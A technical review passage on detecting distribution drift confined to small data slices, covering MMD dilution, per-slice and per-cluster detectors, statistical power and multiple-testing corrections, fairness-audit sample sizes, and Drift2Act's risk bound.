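Data can also drift when the share of each cluster changes, even if the examples in the clusters keep the same inputs and labels. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) tests an extreme form of this prevalence shift. It divides a table into five k-means clusters and draws the stream from one cluster at a time, switching after about a tenth of the dataset. A cluster's share of the incoming data jumps from 0% to 100% when its turn begins and drops back to 0% when it ends.

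This test measures something different from a slice-only transform. During its turn, even a rare cluster is the entire stream, so the model's failures on it show up directly in the overall accuracy. The test is also unusually hard for any model that doesn't retrain. Cabrera Martin and colleagues train their static model on only the first batch, which comes from a single cluster. When the next cluster takes over, the people or objects in the data are unlike any the model trained on. By contrast, a hospital's model has usually already trained on images from the small clinic, and the difficulty starts when the clinic's scanner changes.

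The design is still useful for what the researchers intended, comparing ways to retrain a model when one type of case replaces another. But a fall in accuracy in this test isn't evidence that a covariate shift within a minority slice would cause a similar fall.

Two functions in Cerqueira and colleagues' framework show the difference between these kinds of drift on a single class. One gives every example in a chosen class a different label, which changes the labelling rule. The other randomly drops examples of a chosen class, which changes only how common the class is. For example, dropping half the examples of a class that makes up 15% of the data reduces its share to 7.5/92.5, or about 8%. Neither function alters the inputs of the examples that remain.

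### Controls

Suppose a researcher blurs the images in a minority slice and accuracy inside it falls by 20 points. Accuracy might have fallen as much on any other blurred images, so the result doesn't show that this slice is unusually vulnerable. To test that, the researcher should apply the same blur, at the same strength and on the same schedule, to the whole dataset, to a random slice of equal size and to a majority slice. The table gives a possible set of results.

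| Images altered | Share of the data | Fall in accuracy on altered images | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority slice | 15% | 20 points | 3.0 points |
| Random slice | 15% | 9.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Majority slice | 40% | 6 points | 2.4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |

The minority slice is more vulnerable here, because blur lowers accuracy on it about twice as much as on the average image. If accuracy on the random slice had also fallen by 20 points, the drop would have been a general effect of blur.

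With a fixed classifier, the random slice and the whole dataset should show the same fall in performance, apart from chance. The random slice is still useful because repeating the test with many random slices shows how much the fall varies by chance at that size. A random slice also gives a monitor the same number of altered images as the minority slice, but the images aren't similar to one another. If the monitor detects the minority slice more often than the random one, the cause could be the similarity of its images or a larger response to the blur.

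Applying the same shift to a majority slice shows whether the problem also affects common kinds of image. The shift is easier for a monitor to detect there because the slice contains more images, so a fair comparison of monitors would alter only as many images as the minority slice contains. Any one majority slice may be unusually easy, and testing several reduces that risk. A larger fall in performance on the minority slice still doesn't prove that rarity caused it, because the slice may be harder for other reasons, as in the earlier example of blurred cats.

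Some benchmarks already include part of this. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) covers cases from drift in one class to drift in the whole stream. Giobergia and colleagues vary the subgroup's size from 1% to 100% of the population, and Pullu and colleagues apply an earlier study's image shifts to 10%, 50% and 100% of the test images. Lamaakal and colleagues alter everyone's images in some episodes, but they don't describe a random or majority slice.

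A test also needs runs with no shift, because without them a monitor that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score. Giobergia and de Alfaro use equal numbers of runs with and without drift. Ideally, both runs in a pair feed the model the same images in the same order, so that the shift is the only difference. Lamaakal and colleagues similarly use the same episode, label delays and random numbers for each response when comparing responses to drift.

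The unaltered examples must also be stable, because real data may already contain drift, such as a seasonal change, and a monitor could react to that instead of the added drift. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle each dataset before adding their own drift, start it at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and repeat the procedure 50 times. Shuffling also removes patterns that a deployed monitor would have to handle, such as busy weekdays and quiet weekends. A tester could run the same slice-only shift on both the shuffled and the original order to see how much those patterns matter.

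## Detecting a shift confined to one slice

### Monitors with and without labels

Some drift monitors need correct labels, while others use only the inputs or what the model computes from them. A label-based monitor tracks the model's errors, so it measures the harm directly, but it has to wait for the labels. Giobergia and de Alfaro point out that the wait is short in online advertising, because a company learns almost immediately whether a user clicked. The wait can be longer in a hospital, where the label may depend on a biopsy.

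An input-based monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the data change, even if the change is harmless. But it cannot detect pure concept drift, such as the rise in young women's incomes in the earlier example.

Lamaakal and colleagues use both kinds in Drift2Act. The fullest version of the system computes five signals at each step:

- the squared MMD between the embeddings in the reference and current windows
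- how well a small classifier can tell the two windows apart
- the change in the model's average uncertainty
- the change in calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy
- a slice signal, which looks for change within separate groups

Only the calibration signal needs labels, which arrive 50 steps late in their main tests.

A small slice has little effect on any signal computed over the whole window. If the slice makes up a fraction p of the window, average uncertainty and the error rate change by only p times their change inside the slice, and squared MMD is diluted even more.

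### How squared MMD dilutes a local change

MMD depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. Drift2Act uses

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. A kernel of this kind implicitly turns each embedding u into a longer vector φ(u), so that k(u, v) is the dot product of φ(u) and φ(v). Let μ be the average of these vectors over a distribution. The squared MMD between two distributions is the squared distance between their averages.

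Now let only one slice change, while its share stays at p. Call the average for everything outside the slice μ_R, and the averages for the slice before and after the change μ_S and μ_S′. The averages for the whole dataset are

before: (1 − p) μ_R + p μ_S
after: (1 − p) μ_R + p μ_S′.

The part from outside the slice cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves p(μ_S′ − μ_S). Squaring its length gives

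MMD²(whole dataset) = p² × MMD²(slice).

For a 15% slice, p² is 0.0225, so the global value is less than a fortieth of the slice's own. For a 2% slice, p² is 0.0004. The formula assumes the same σ for both comparisons, but Drift2Act sets σ from the median distance between embeddings, so a monitor that recalculated σ within each slice would get a somewhat different factor.

The classifier signal shrinks less. It is an AUC, here the probability that the classifier ranks a random current input above a random reference input, and it is 0.5 when the windows are indistinguishable. If a perfect classifier could recognise every altered input, and every input of the kind that the shift replaced, the AUC would be

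0.5 + p − p²/2,

or about 0.64 for a 15% slice. In practice the classifier would have to learn what the altered inputs look like from about 38 examples.

### Testing the slice alone

A monitor can avoid the dilution by comparing the slice's current inputs only with the slice's reference inputs. This leaves 38 current inputs instead of 256, which makes the estimate noisier, but avoiding the dilution is worth the added noise.

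When nothing has changed, an estimate of squared MMD from n current and m reference inputs has random noise roughly proportional to 1/n + 1/m. Testing only the slice, which makes up a share p of each window, multiplies this noise by 1/p and the signal by 1/p², so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about 1/p. In the table's example, the slice's own squared MMD is 0.04 and the noise is 0.2 × (1/n + 1/m).

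| Inputs compared | Current inputs | Squared MMD | Noise | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole windows | 256 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1.0 |
| The 15% slice only | 38 | 0.04 | 0.0059 | 6.8 |

In the whole window, the shift is about as large as an ordinary chance fluctuation. Inside the slice it is hard to miss.

Measuring the error rate on the slice alone also makes a shift easier to detect, but the gain is smaller. The slice's error rate rises 1/p times as much as the overall rate, while the noise grows by a factor of about 1/√p, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of about 1/√p. For a slice that makes up 15% of the data, that factor is 2.6, compared with 6.7 for squared MMD.

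These gains depend on choosing the right slice. Suppose the monitor watches a cluster in which a fraction a of the inputs belong to the drifting subgroup (its purity), and which contains a fraction r of that subgroup (its recall). If those members change in the same way as the rest of the subgroup, squared MMD inside the cluster is a² times the subgroup's own. The cluster has r/a times as many inputs as the subgroup, so its noise is a/r times the subgroup's. Compared with testing the whole window, the ratio of signal to noise therefore changes by a factor of

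a × r / p.

For a subgroup with a 15% share, a cluster with 75% purity and 60% recall gives a factor of 3. A cluster unrelated to the drift makes detection harder. If it holds a random 15% of the data, its purity and recall are both 15%, and the factor is 0.15.

When the subgroup is very rare, even a poor cluster can help a lot. In Sohoni and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, waterbirds on land were about 1.2% of the training images, and one cluster had a purity of at least 19% and a recall of at least 91%. At those minimums the factor is about 15, compared with 86 for a perfect slice.

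### Drift2Act's slice monitor

Drift2Act groups the inputs by a recorded attribute if it has one, and otherwise by k-means clusters of the embeddings. For each group g, it computes the squared MMD between the group's current and reference members. The slice signal is the largest of these values:

z_slice = max over g of MMD²_g.

The system also computes the change in uncertainty for each group, but this doesn't enter the slice signal.

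Lamaakal and colleagues give two formulas for squared MMD. The one in their main text takes the squared distance between the two window averages. It includes each input's similarity to itself, so it tends to be positive even when nothing has changed. Their appendix gives the version they say they use, an unbiased estimator that leaves out these self-comparisons:

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity between pairs of different current inputs, plus the average similarity between pairs of different reference inputs, minus twice the average similarity between a current input and a reference input.

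The choice matters most for small groups. With Drift2Act's setting for σ, two embeddings at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.61. If that is typical of the pairs in every group, then without drift the main-text formula averages about 0.002 for the whole windows, 0.011 for a 15% slice and 0.086 for a 2% slice, which has only about five current inputs. A 15% slice with a real shift of 0.04 would average about 0.051, so the maximum would usually come from the 2% slice even though that slice had not shifted.

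The unbiased estimator averages zero for an unchanged group of any size, but its estimates vary more for small groups. The noise formula in the table gives a noise level of 0.044 for the 2% slice and 0.0059 for the 15% slice. A real shift of 0.04 in the 15% slice is therefore nearly seven times that slice's noise level, but smaller than an ordinary fluctuation in the 2% slice. With several slices as small as 2%, one of them will often produce the maximum by chance.

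Drift2Act rescales the slice signal by its mean and spread under normal conditions, but only after taking the maximum across groups. This can prevent constant false alarms, because the normal range then includes the noise from tiny groups, but a clear shift in a larger group can stay within that range. It would be better to divide each group's value by its own noise before taking the maximum, and then set an alarm threshold that allows for the number of groups. The shifted slice in the example would then score 6.8, while an unchanged 2% slice would usually score below 2.

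The smallest groups may have no value to rescale, because the unbiased formula compares different inputs within the current window and so needs at least two. If a monitor grouped DomainNet images by predicted category, a category of average size would have fewer than two images in about 83% of windows. The monitor would have to use longer windows or merge categories.

A similar problem affects the population stability index (PSI), which companies often use to compare how inputs are spread over r categories in two samples. If category j has share p_j in one sample and q_j in the other,

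PSI = Σⱼ (p_j − q_j) log(p_j / q_j).

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means action is needed. Ba (2026) argues in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cutoffs have no statistical basis, because chance alone produces larger values in smaller samples. With ten categories, the correct threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 0.338 if each sample has 100 inputs and 0.034 if each has 1,000. Applying the usual cutoffs to every slice would therefore produce too many alarms in small slices and miss real changes in large ones.

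Detection also takes time, because the current window has to fill with new inputs. Fifteen steps after a sudden shift in a 15% slice, a window of 256 contains only about two altered images. Lamaakal and colleagues report an average detection delay of 15 steps for their full system on the CIFAR-10 stream. That stream also includes drift that isn't confined to a slice, which probably explains most of the quick detections. Some may also be false alarms that came just after the drift began.

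None of their experiments measures the effect of the slice signal alone. The closest one uses only MMD instead of the full set of signals, which lengthens the average delay from 20 to 24 steps on Camelyon17 and from 24 to 29 on DomainNet. But this removes several signals at once, and the main drift is a move to a new hospital in Camelyon17 and to a new style of picture in DomainNet, so the result is only weak evidence about drift in a small slice.

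### Label-based detectors and small subgroups

Giobergia and colleagues used their artificial loan applications to measure how detection depends on the size of the drifting subgroup. They tested four detectors, each of which watches the model's errors on the whole population:

- **DDM** is the 2004 detector of Gama and colleagues, which tracks the error rate.
- **EDDM** tracks the distance between one error and the next, to catch gradual changes sooner.
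- **HDDM** compares recent data with older data, using a mathematical bound on how far an average can stray by chance.
- **FHDDM** applies the same kind of bound to smaller windows, to react faster.

The experiment had 100 runs for each subgroup size between 1% and 100% of the population, half of them with drift. Each run trained a small decision tree on 10,000 applications before the stream began. A detector can go off several times in one run, so 30% of the runs were used to decide how many detections should count as an alarm, and the detectors were scored on the rest.

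All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none gave satisfactory results on smaller subgroups. The false alarm rate hardly depended on the subgroup's size, so the poor results came from missed drifts. As the subgroup grew, DDM improved at a smaller size than the other detectors did, and EDDM needed the largest subgroups.

A shortage of data can't fully explain these failures, because each run has 200,000 labelled applications. If the overall error rate rose from 20% to 22%, the difference between 50,000 applications before the change and 50,000 after it would be nearly eight times its standard error. A detector that examines a few hundred applications at a time has little chance of detecting that rise. Some of the drifts were probably also very mild, since the old and new approval rules can give the same result for most of the subgroup.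 The 10% limit therefore applies to these detectors in this test, and a monitor that used longer windows might do better.

### DriftInspector

DriftInspector tests every subgroup separately. If the model got c examples right and w wrong in a subgroup during one window, the system estimates its accuracy there as

m = (c + 1) / (c + w + 2),

with variance

v = (c + 1)(w + 1) / [(c + w + 2)² (c + w + 3)].

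Adding 1 to each count prevents the system from treating a subgroup with three correct answers and no errors as certain to be perfect. It then compares the reference and current windows:

t = |m_ref − m_cur| / √(v_ref + v_cur).

The system raises an alarm if t exceeds 5 for any subgroup. This threshold would be strict for a single test, but the system tests many thousands of subgroups, and some will show large differences by chance. Giobergia and de Alfaro found that a threshold of about 5 worked best on the Adult dataset when the drifting subgroup made up less than 10% of the data.

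In the main Adult tests, each window holds about 4,070 people, so a subgroup with a 1% share has about 41 members. If the model goes from 37 correct answers out of 41 to 20, t is about 4.4 and the subgroup triggers no alarm. If it goes from 37 to 4, t is about 11, which is enough to trigger one. For the smallest subgroups, the system can therefore detect a collapse in accuracy but may miss a fall of 40 percentage points.

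Giobergia and de Alfaro compared DriftInspector with seven detectors that monitor only the model's overall performance, four of which are in the table. Page–Hinkley is based on the work of Page and Hinkley mentioned earlier. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and searches it for a point where the averages before and after differ significantly. KSWIN uses a standard test for a difference between two distributions to compare windows.

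| Detector | Adult: missed drifts | Adult: false alarms | CelebA: missed drifts | CelebA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Page–Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| KSWIN | 39.4% | 41.5% | 1.7% | 86.1% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% |

On Adult, DriftInspector missed the fewest drifts and had few false alarms. On CelebA, Page–Hinkley and KSWIN missed slightly fewer drifts than DriftInspector but raised alarms in most of the runs without drift.

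These figures are averages over subgroups of many sizes, so a different mix of sizes would give different figures. On Adult, as in the loan experiment, the detectors were almost perfect once the drifting subgroup reached about 10% of the data, and DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller subgroups. DriftInspector also uses a different statistical test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking at subgroups. Running DDM on each subgroup, with a threshold adjusted for the number of subgroups, would help to separate the two effects.

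The tests also favour DriftInspector because the researchers defined each drifting subgroup by the same kind of recorded attributes that the system monitors, so it could usually monitor exactly the right group. If nobody had recorded who had a pacemaker, the system would have to rely on other attributes that happened to overlap with having one.

### One detector per cluster

If no suitable attributes are available, a label-based monitor can track errors by cluster. Cabrera Martin and colleagues give each k-means cluster its own ADWIN detector. The monitor assigns each example to the nearest cluster and updates that cluster's detector with whether the prediction was correct. If any detector raises an alarm, the system retrains the model. The method needs a label for every example soon after the prediction.

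In their test streams, each cluster makes up the entire stream during its turn, so the results are more about choosing when to retrain than about detecting a shift inside a small slice.

The researchers also varied how well the monitor's clusters matched those that generated the stream. In the matched set-up, the generator and the monitor both use five clusters and the same random seed. In the mismatched set-ups, the monitor uses three or ten clusters, a different seed, or both. Even in the matched set-up, the two sets of clusters are unlikely to coincide, because the monitor finds its clusters in the first batch, which comes entirely from one of the generator's five clusters. The monitor therefore divides this one cluster into five pieces and later assigns very different data to whichever piece is nearest.

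On three classification datasets, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) averaged 78.6% accuracy with one detector per cluster and 77.0% with a single detector for the whole stream. The cluster method did better for seven of the eleven models and worse for four. One of the four was XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, which averaged 71.0% with the cluster method and 72.4% with the single detector. The figures for the cluster method appear to pool matched and mismatched set-ups.

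Cabrera Martin and colleagues averaged accuracy over the batches within each run and did not repeat the runs independently, so a difference of 1.6 points could be due to the random seed. The cluster method also retrains on the current batch and the one before it, while the single-detector method uses only the current batch. With a random forest, the cluster method retrained on about 3,930 examples on average, and the single-detector method on 1,650. The extra data alone could explain the cluster method's better accuracy.

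The study included two other methods to test whether clusters work better than other ways of dividing the monitoring. One assigns detectors to random sets of features and the other to fixed blocks of features. But every detector in these methods receives the same overall stream of errors, so each behaves like the single detector, and the comparison can't show whether the choice of clusters matters. The two methods' average accuracy was identical to the single detector's for ten of the eleven models.

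### Changes in a slice's share

A monitor that looks only inside slices will miss a prevalence shift. In the earlier example, where pacemaker patients go from 5% to 15% of a hospital's X-rays, the group's squared MMD stays at zero. The global value does change. When a subgroup's share goes from p to p′ and nothing else changes,

MMD²(whole dataset) = (p′ − p)² × ‖μ_S − μ_R‖².

The second factor is the squared MMD between the subgroup and everyone else. In this example, the first factor is 0.10², or 0.01.

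In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), Koch, Schürch and colleagues studied how to detect when a model validated on one mix of patients or imaging conditions is used on another, for instance in hospitals with poorer images. They tried several modern statistical tests of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, using tissue samples and photographs of the retina. They concluded that tests based on training a classifier to tell the two sets apart could be particularly useful for monitoring medical AI after its release. They showed that a monitor can detect a change in the mix of subgroups, which is a different problem from detecting a new stain or scanner within one subgroup.

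Tracking each cluster's share of inputs can also detect shifts that comparing inputs within clusters would miss. A shift can move inputs into another cluster, and those that stay behind may look nearly normal. In the earlier example of points on a line, lowering the minority's value from 12 to 9.5 emptied its cluster. No current inputs would remain for computing that cluster's MMD, but its share would fall from 10% to zero.

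Ba describes a standard test for such changes, the G-test. It counts the inputs in each category in both samples and compares each count O with the count E that one would expect if the two samples came from the same distribution:

G = 2 Σ O log(O / E),

where the sum covers every category in both samples. For r categories, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when nothing has changed. With ten clusters, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm when G exceeds 16.9. The approximation needs an expected count of at least 5 in every category, which a 2% cluster only just reaches in a window of 256.

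### Locating the drift

A G-test shows that some shares have changed, but not which ones. Ba therefore divides G into a contribution from each category and suggests listing every category that contributes more than 2/r of the total, where r is the number of categories (20% for ten categories). Ba presents this cutoff as a choice about what to report and gives no error rate for it. Even if nothing has changed, chance will usually push at least one of ten categories over 20%, so each listed category still needs its own test.

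Ba also gives each contribution a sign, meant to show whether the category has grown or shrunk. With two samples, though, the formula can never give a negative contribution, so one has to compare the category's shares directly to find the direction of a change.

Locating a drift often takes more data than detecting it, because an overall test can add up weak evidence from many places. Suppose ten clusters each have 10% of a very large reference sample. In the current data, five rise to 12% and five fall to 8%. To detect this with 80% probability, the G-test needs about 390 current inputs. A separate test for one of the clusters that rose, corrected for ten comparisons, needs about 3,100. With 390 inputs, the G-test would usually detect the drift, but separate tests would give little indication of which clusters had grown or shrunk.

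When drift is concentrated in one cluster, the G-test and a separate test for that cluster need similar numbers of inputs. If one cluster rises from 10% to 14% and the other nine shrink evenly, the G-test needs about 880 inputs and the separate test about 800. A change in one small subgroup should therefore be easy to locate if the monitor has a cluster that matches it. If k-means has split the subgroup among several clusters, the evidence is spread across them.

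Overlapping subgroups cause another difficulty. In the CelebA test described earlier, where Giobergia and de Alfaro blurred the images that had four particular labels, DriftInspector ranked the blurred subgroup only 17th by t. The top four were narrower versions of it. One of them added heavy makeup, an oval face and arched eyebrows, and its accuracy changed by 91 points, compared with 62 for the whole blurred subgroup. An engineer who read only the top of the list would have found the right kind of photograph but might have thought the problem was narrower than it was.

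Giobergia and de Alfaro scored the rankings with nDCG, which gives more credit for placing strongly affected subgroups near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. For the top ten subgroups, DriftInspector averaged 0.71 on Adult and 0.98 on CelebA, compared with 0.15 and 0.31 for random orders. A subgroup's relevance depends on the fraction of its members that the researchers altered, so a narrow group inside the blurred one counts as much as the whole blurred group. A ranking can therefore score almost perfectly without showing where the drift ends.

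## Slice size and the power to detect a failure

A monitor can test the right slice and still miss a failure because the window holds too few examples from that slice. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change of a given size. Power is often low for small slices, and testing many slices at once lowers it further.

### The two-proportion test

If a model's true accuracy on a slice is a, its measured accuracy on n random examples varies by chance, with a standard error of

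√(a(1 − a) / n).

In the running example, the slice makes up 15% of the data, so a current window of 256 inputs holds about 38 of its examples and a reference window of 2,048 holds about 307. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 4.9 percentage points on the 38 examples and 1.7 points on the 307.

To decide whether accuracy has changed, a two-proportion test computes

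z = (a_ref − a_cur) / √(ā(1 − ā)(1/n_ref + 1/n_cur)),

where ā is the accuracy on both sets of examples combined. A test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the model got 276 of the 307 reference examples right, it has to get at least 8 of the 38 current ones wrong to trigger an alarm. When accuracy has fallen to 80%, it gets 7.6 wrong on average, so the test misses the fall about half the time.

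The table gives the power for slices of three sizes, assuming every example is labelled. The figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest slice.

| Slice share | Current examples | Reference examples | Power, 90% to 70% | Power, 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 38 | 307 | 88% | 47% |
| 5% | 13 | 102 | 53% | 24% |
| 2% | 5 | 41 | 31% | 15% |

Testing overall accuracy would be less likely to detect the failure. A fall from 90% to 70% in the 15% slice lowers overall accuracy by 3 points, and the same test on all 256 inputs would detect that drop only 33% of the time.

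Detecting a small fall takes many more examples than detecting a large one. With a reference set eight times as large as the current one, detecting a 20-point fall with 80% power takes about 29 current examples, a 10-point fall about 100, and a 5-point fall about 360. If a slice makes up 2% of the data, collecting 100 examples from it takes a window of about 5,000 inputs.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) found a similar dependence on group size in a fairness simulation. Its method confirmed a planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120.

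Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for models that accept or reject people. Suppose a model rejects half of all applicants. It would reject all four members of a group by chance 6% of the time, so even four rejections out of four aren't significant at the 5% level. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range a "no-power zone".

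A fixed accuracy cutoff has the same fault as the PSI cutoffs described earlier. Suppose a team flags every slice with a measured accuracy below 85%. It will flag a 38-example slice with a true accuracy of 90% about 17% of the time, but it will almost never flag a 5,000-example slice whose true accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%. Ferrara instead recommends ordinary significance tests for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones.

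### Testing many slices

If a monitor runs 20 independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then gets a false alarm rate of 0.25%, and z has to exceed 3.02 instead of 1.96.

For the 15% slice, this correction lowers power from 88% to 65% for detecting a 20-point fall, and from 47% to 17% for detecting a 10-point fall. Restoring 80% power would take about 1.8 times as many examples as before.

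Twenty slices with 15% of the data each would have to overlap. If the monitor instead divides the data into 20 separate slices of equal size, each has 5% of the data and about 13 current examples. The power to detect a 20-point fall in one of them is only 24% after the correction. Dividing the data more finely reduces power because the slices are smaller and the threshold is stricter.

Bissoto and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in their chest X-ray study, where they compared each group with all the other images. They reported accuracies with Wilson intervals, which work better for small groups than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". If a model gets 13 out of 13 right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 100%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 77% to 100%.

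Other corrections can reduce power less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it suits a team that can investigate several slices and tolerate a few false alarms. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the data to estimate how the test results vary together. This helps when slices overlap, because 20 overlapping slices provide fewer than 20 independent chances of a false alarm.

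Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for medical imaging, warn that some metrics don't allow valid comparisons between groups with different base rates. For example, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate in a group where 5% have the disease and 70% accurate in one where 30% do, although it misses every case in both.

Statistical corrections can't make up for too little data. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested a model that reads heart ultrasounds and measured better performance for white patients than for Black or Asian patients. The groups of Black and Asian patients were so small that the difference wasn't significant even before correcting for multiple tests. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model performs equally well across these groups.

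### The lowest of many noisy accuracies

When a model does equally well on every slice, the lowest measured accuracy can be about 10 points too low, as in the earlier example of 40 clusters. The bias is smaller, but still present, when one slice really is worse. Suppose a researcher measures a model on 20 slices with 38 examples each, and the true accuracy is 80% on one slice and 90% on the other 19. The lowest measured accuracy averages about 77%, and it comes from the wrong slice about half the time. When it does, measuring that slice again on new examples would not reveal which slice is really the worst.

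Taking the minimum over time as well as over groups increases the bias. Lamaakal and colleagues report the lowest worst-group accuracy across all windows affected by drift, so one unlucky window for one group can determine the result.

The same bias affects the largest gap between any two groups. An audit that tests more combinations of attributes tends to find larger gaps, because it makes more comparisons and the groups are smaller.

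### Two audits of patient groups

Two studies from 2026 calculated how many of their patient groups were large enough to test. The studies looked for different effects, neither of which was a fall in accuracy after a shift.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited models that predict disease in artificial patient records and asked how many patients it would take to detect an equalised-odds difference of 0.05. This difference is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the model recognises patients who have the disease and the other in how often it wrongly flags patients who don't.

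The study estimated that 80% power requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of its 78 groups was that large. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The study's simulations gave only 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so the true requirement is probably about 9,500.

The number is so high because the gap is small and only patients with the disease count towards the recognition rate. Roy and colleagues approximate the smallest detectable gap as

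2.8 × √(2q(1 − q) / n⁺),

where n⁺ is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group and q is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. By this formula, a gap of 0.05 needs about 1,320 such patients per group, while a gap of 0.20 needs only 82. A group that is far too small for their 0.05 target could still reveal a large failure.

Across age groups, the gap averaged 0.113 and wasn't significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had about 30 patients with the disease, so the smallest detectable gap was 0.33. Roy and colleagues point out that this audit can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one tested on too little data.

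The largest gap, 0.703, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had about three patients with the disease, and the formula gives a smallest detectable gap of 1.02, larger than any possible gap. Roy and colleagues did not test these combinations for significance and reported the gaps only as descriptions. With 14 groups and so few patients in some of them, chance probably explains part of the 0.703 gap.

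The formula is only a guide. Differences between areas with different levels of deprivation averaged 0.542, less than the supposed minimum of 0.67, yet were significant for all 16 diseases. One reason may be that the formula is based only on the smallest group, but a significant difference can come from larger groups.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) examined whether two models that predict death in hospital, a random forest and a logistic regression, differed in AUC within groups of real intensive-care patients. The study set 0.10 as the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Although it had about 50,650 test patients, only 57 of the 156 groups for which it could calculate a required size were large enough for the study to detect that difference reliably.

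| Groups defined by | Share with enough data |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 75.0% |
| Two attributes | 31.3% |
| Three attributes | 0.0% |

Power depends on more than the number of patients. The group of 3,386 heart patients provided enough power, but a group of 4,106 patients under 40 with no other recorded illnesses did not. AUC compares patients who died with patients who survived, and probably few of these younger patients died.

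The study also ranked the groups by a score that combined the difference between the models with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over, one of the groups without enough data, had the highest score. In a separate check, the ranking had almost no correlation (0.032) with the size of the differences in another sample of patients. A hospital that investigated only the top-ranked groups might therefore have chosen different ones with a different sample.

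A test with low power can also produce many false alarms. In simulations with 25 patients per group and no true difference, the detection procedure reported a difference 60.6% of the time. Its formulas assume larger samples, and their predictions were closer to the simulated results at about 200 patients.

### Drift2Act's risk bound

Drift2Act requires evidence that a model is still good enough, whereas the tests so far look for evidence that it has become worse. It lets the model predict only if an upper bound on its error rate is at most 0.20, and otherwise hands the inputs to a fallback such as human review. When data are scarce, this rule stops a model that a significance test would tend to leave running.

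To calculate the bound, the system draws n examples at random from a window of 1,024, obtains their labels, and adds a margin to the observed error rate:

bound = observed error rate + √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n).

Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. Lamaakal and colleagues set it at 0.05. The system requests 8, 32 or 64 labels per check, depending on how worrying the signals are. With 64 labels the margin is 0.304, so the bound exceeds 0.20 even if the model makes no errors. A tighter formula, for samples in which no example appears twice, gives a margin of 0.294.

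To allow for repeating the check at every step, the system also replaces δ with 6δ/(π²t²) at step t, which makes the margin grow slowly with time. Labels arrive 50 steps late, so the first full window of labelled examples is available at about step 1,074, when the margin for 64 labels is 0.45.

The next table shows how many labels the system would need to certify a model that made no errors. The last column shows the results of the same formulas for a slice of about 154 examples, or 15% of the window.

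| Formula | Whole window of 1,024 | Slice of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula, without the correction over time | 173 | 173, more than the slice holds |
| Main formula, at step 1,074 | 373 | 373, more than the slice holds |
| Tighter formula, without the correction over time | 145 | 78 |
| Tighter formula, at step 1,074 | 269 | 107 |

The system could reach these numbers by combining labels from several checks, but the published algorithm draws a new sample at every step and calculates the error rate from that sample alone. It reuses an earlier label only if it draws the same example again.

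The main text's description is less clear and could include every label observed so far in the window. The results also suggest that the experiments used more labels than the algorithm allows. If the bound were always above 0.20, the system would intervene at every step, but Lamaakal and colleagues report unnecessary interventions at only 9% to 13% of steps.

Simply adding the earlier labels would break the guarantee, which requires every example in the window to have an equal chance of selection. If the system draws 8 examples per step, an example that has been in the window for 100 steps has a 54% chance of being labeled, compared with 0.8% for one that has just entered. The combined sample would contain too many old examples. After a sudden shift, the old examples are the unaltered ones, so the estimated error rate would be too low.

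A simple alternative is to decide at random, as each input arrives, whether to label it. Labelling one input in five would give every input the same chance of selection and produce about 205 labels per window, which the system could reuse at every step. That is enough for the 173 labels in the table but not for the 373. At that rate, Drift2Act's budget of 3,000 labels would last for about 15,000 inputs.

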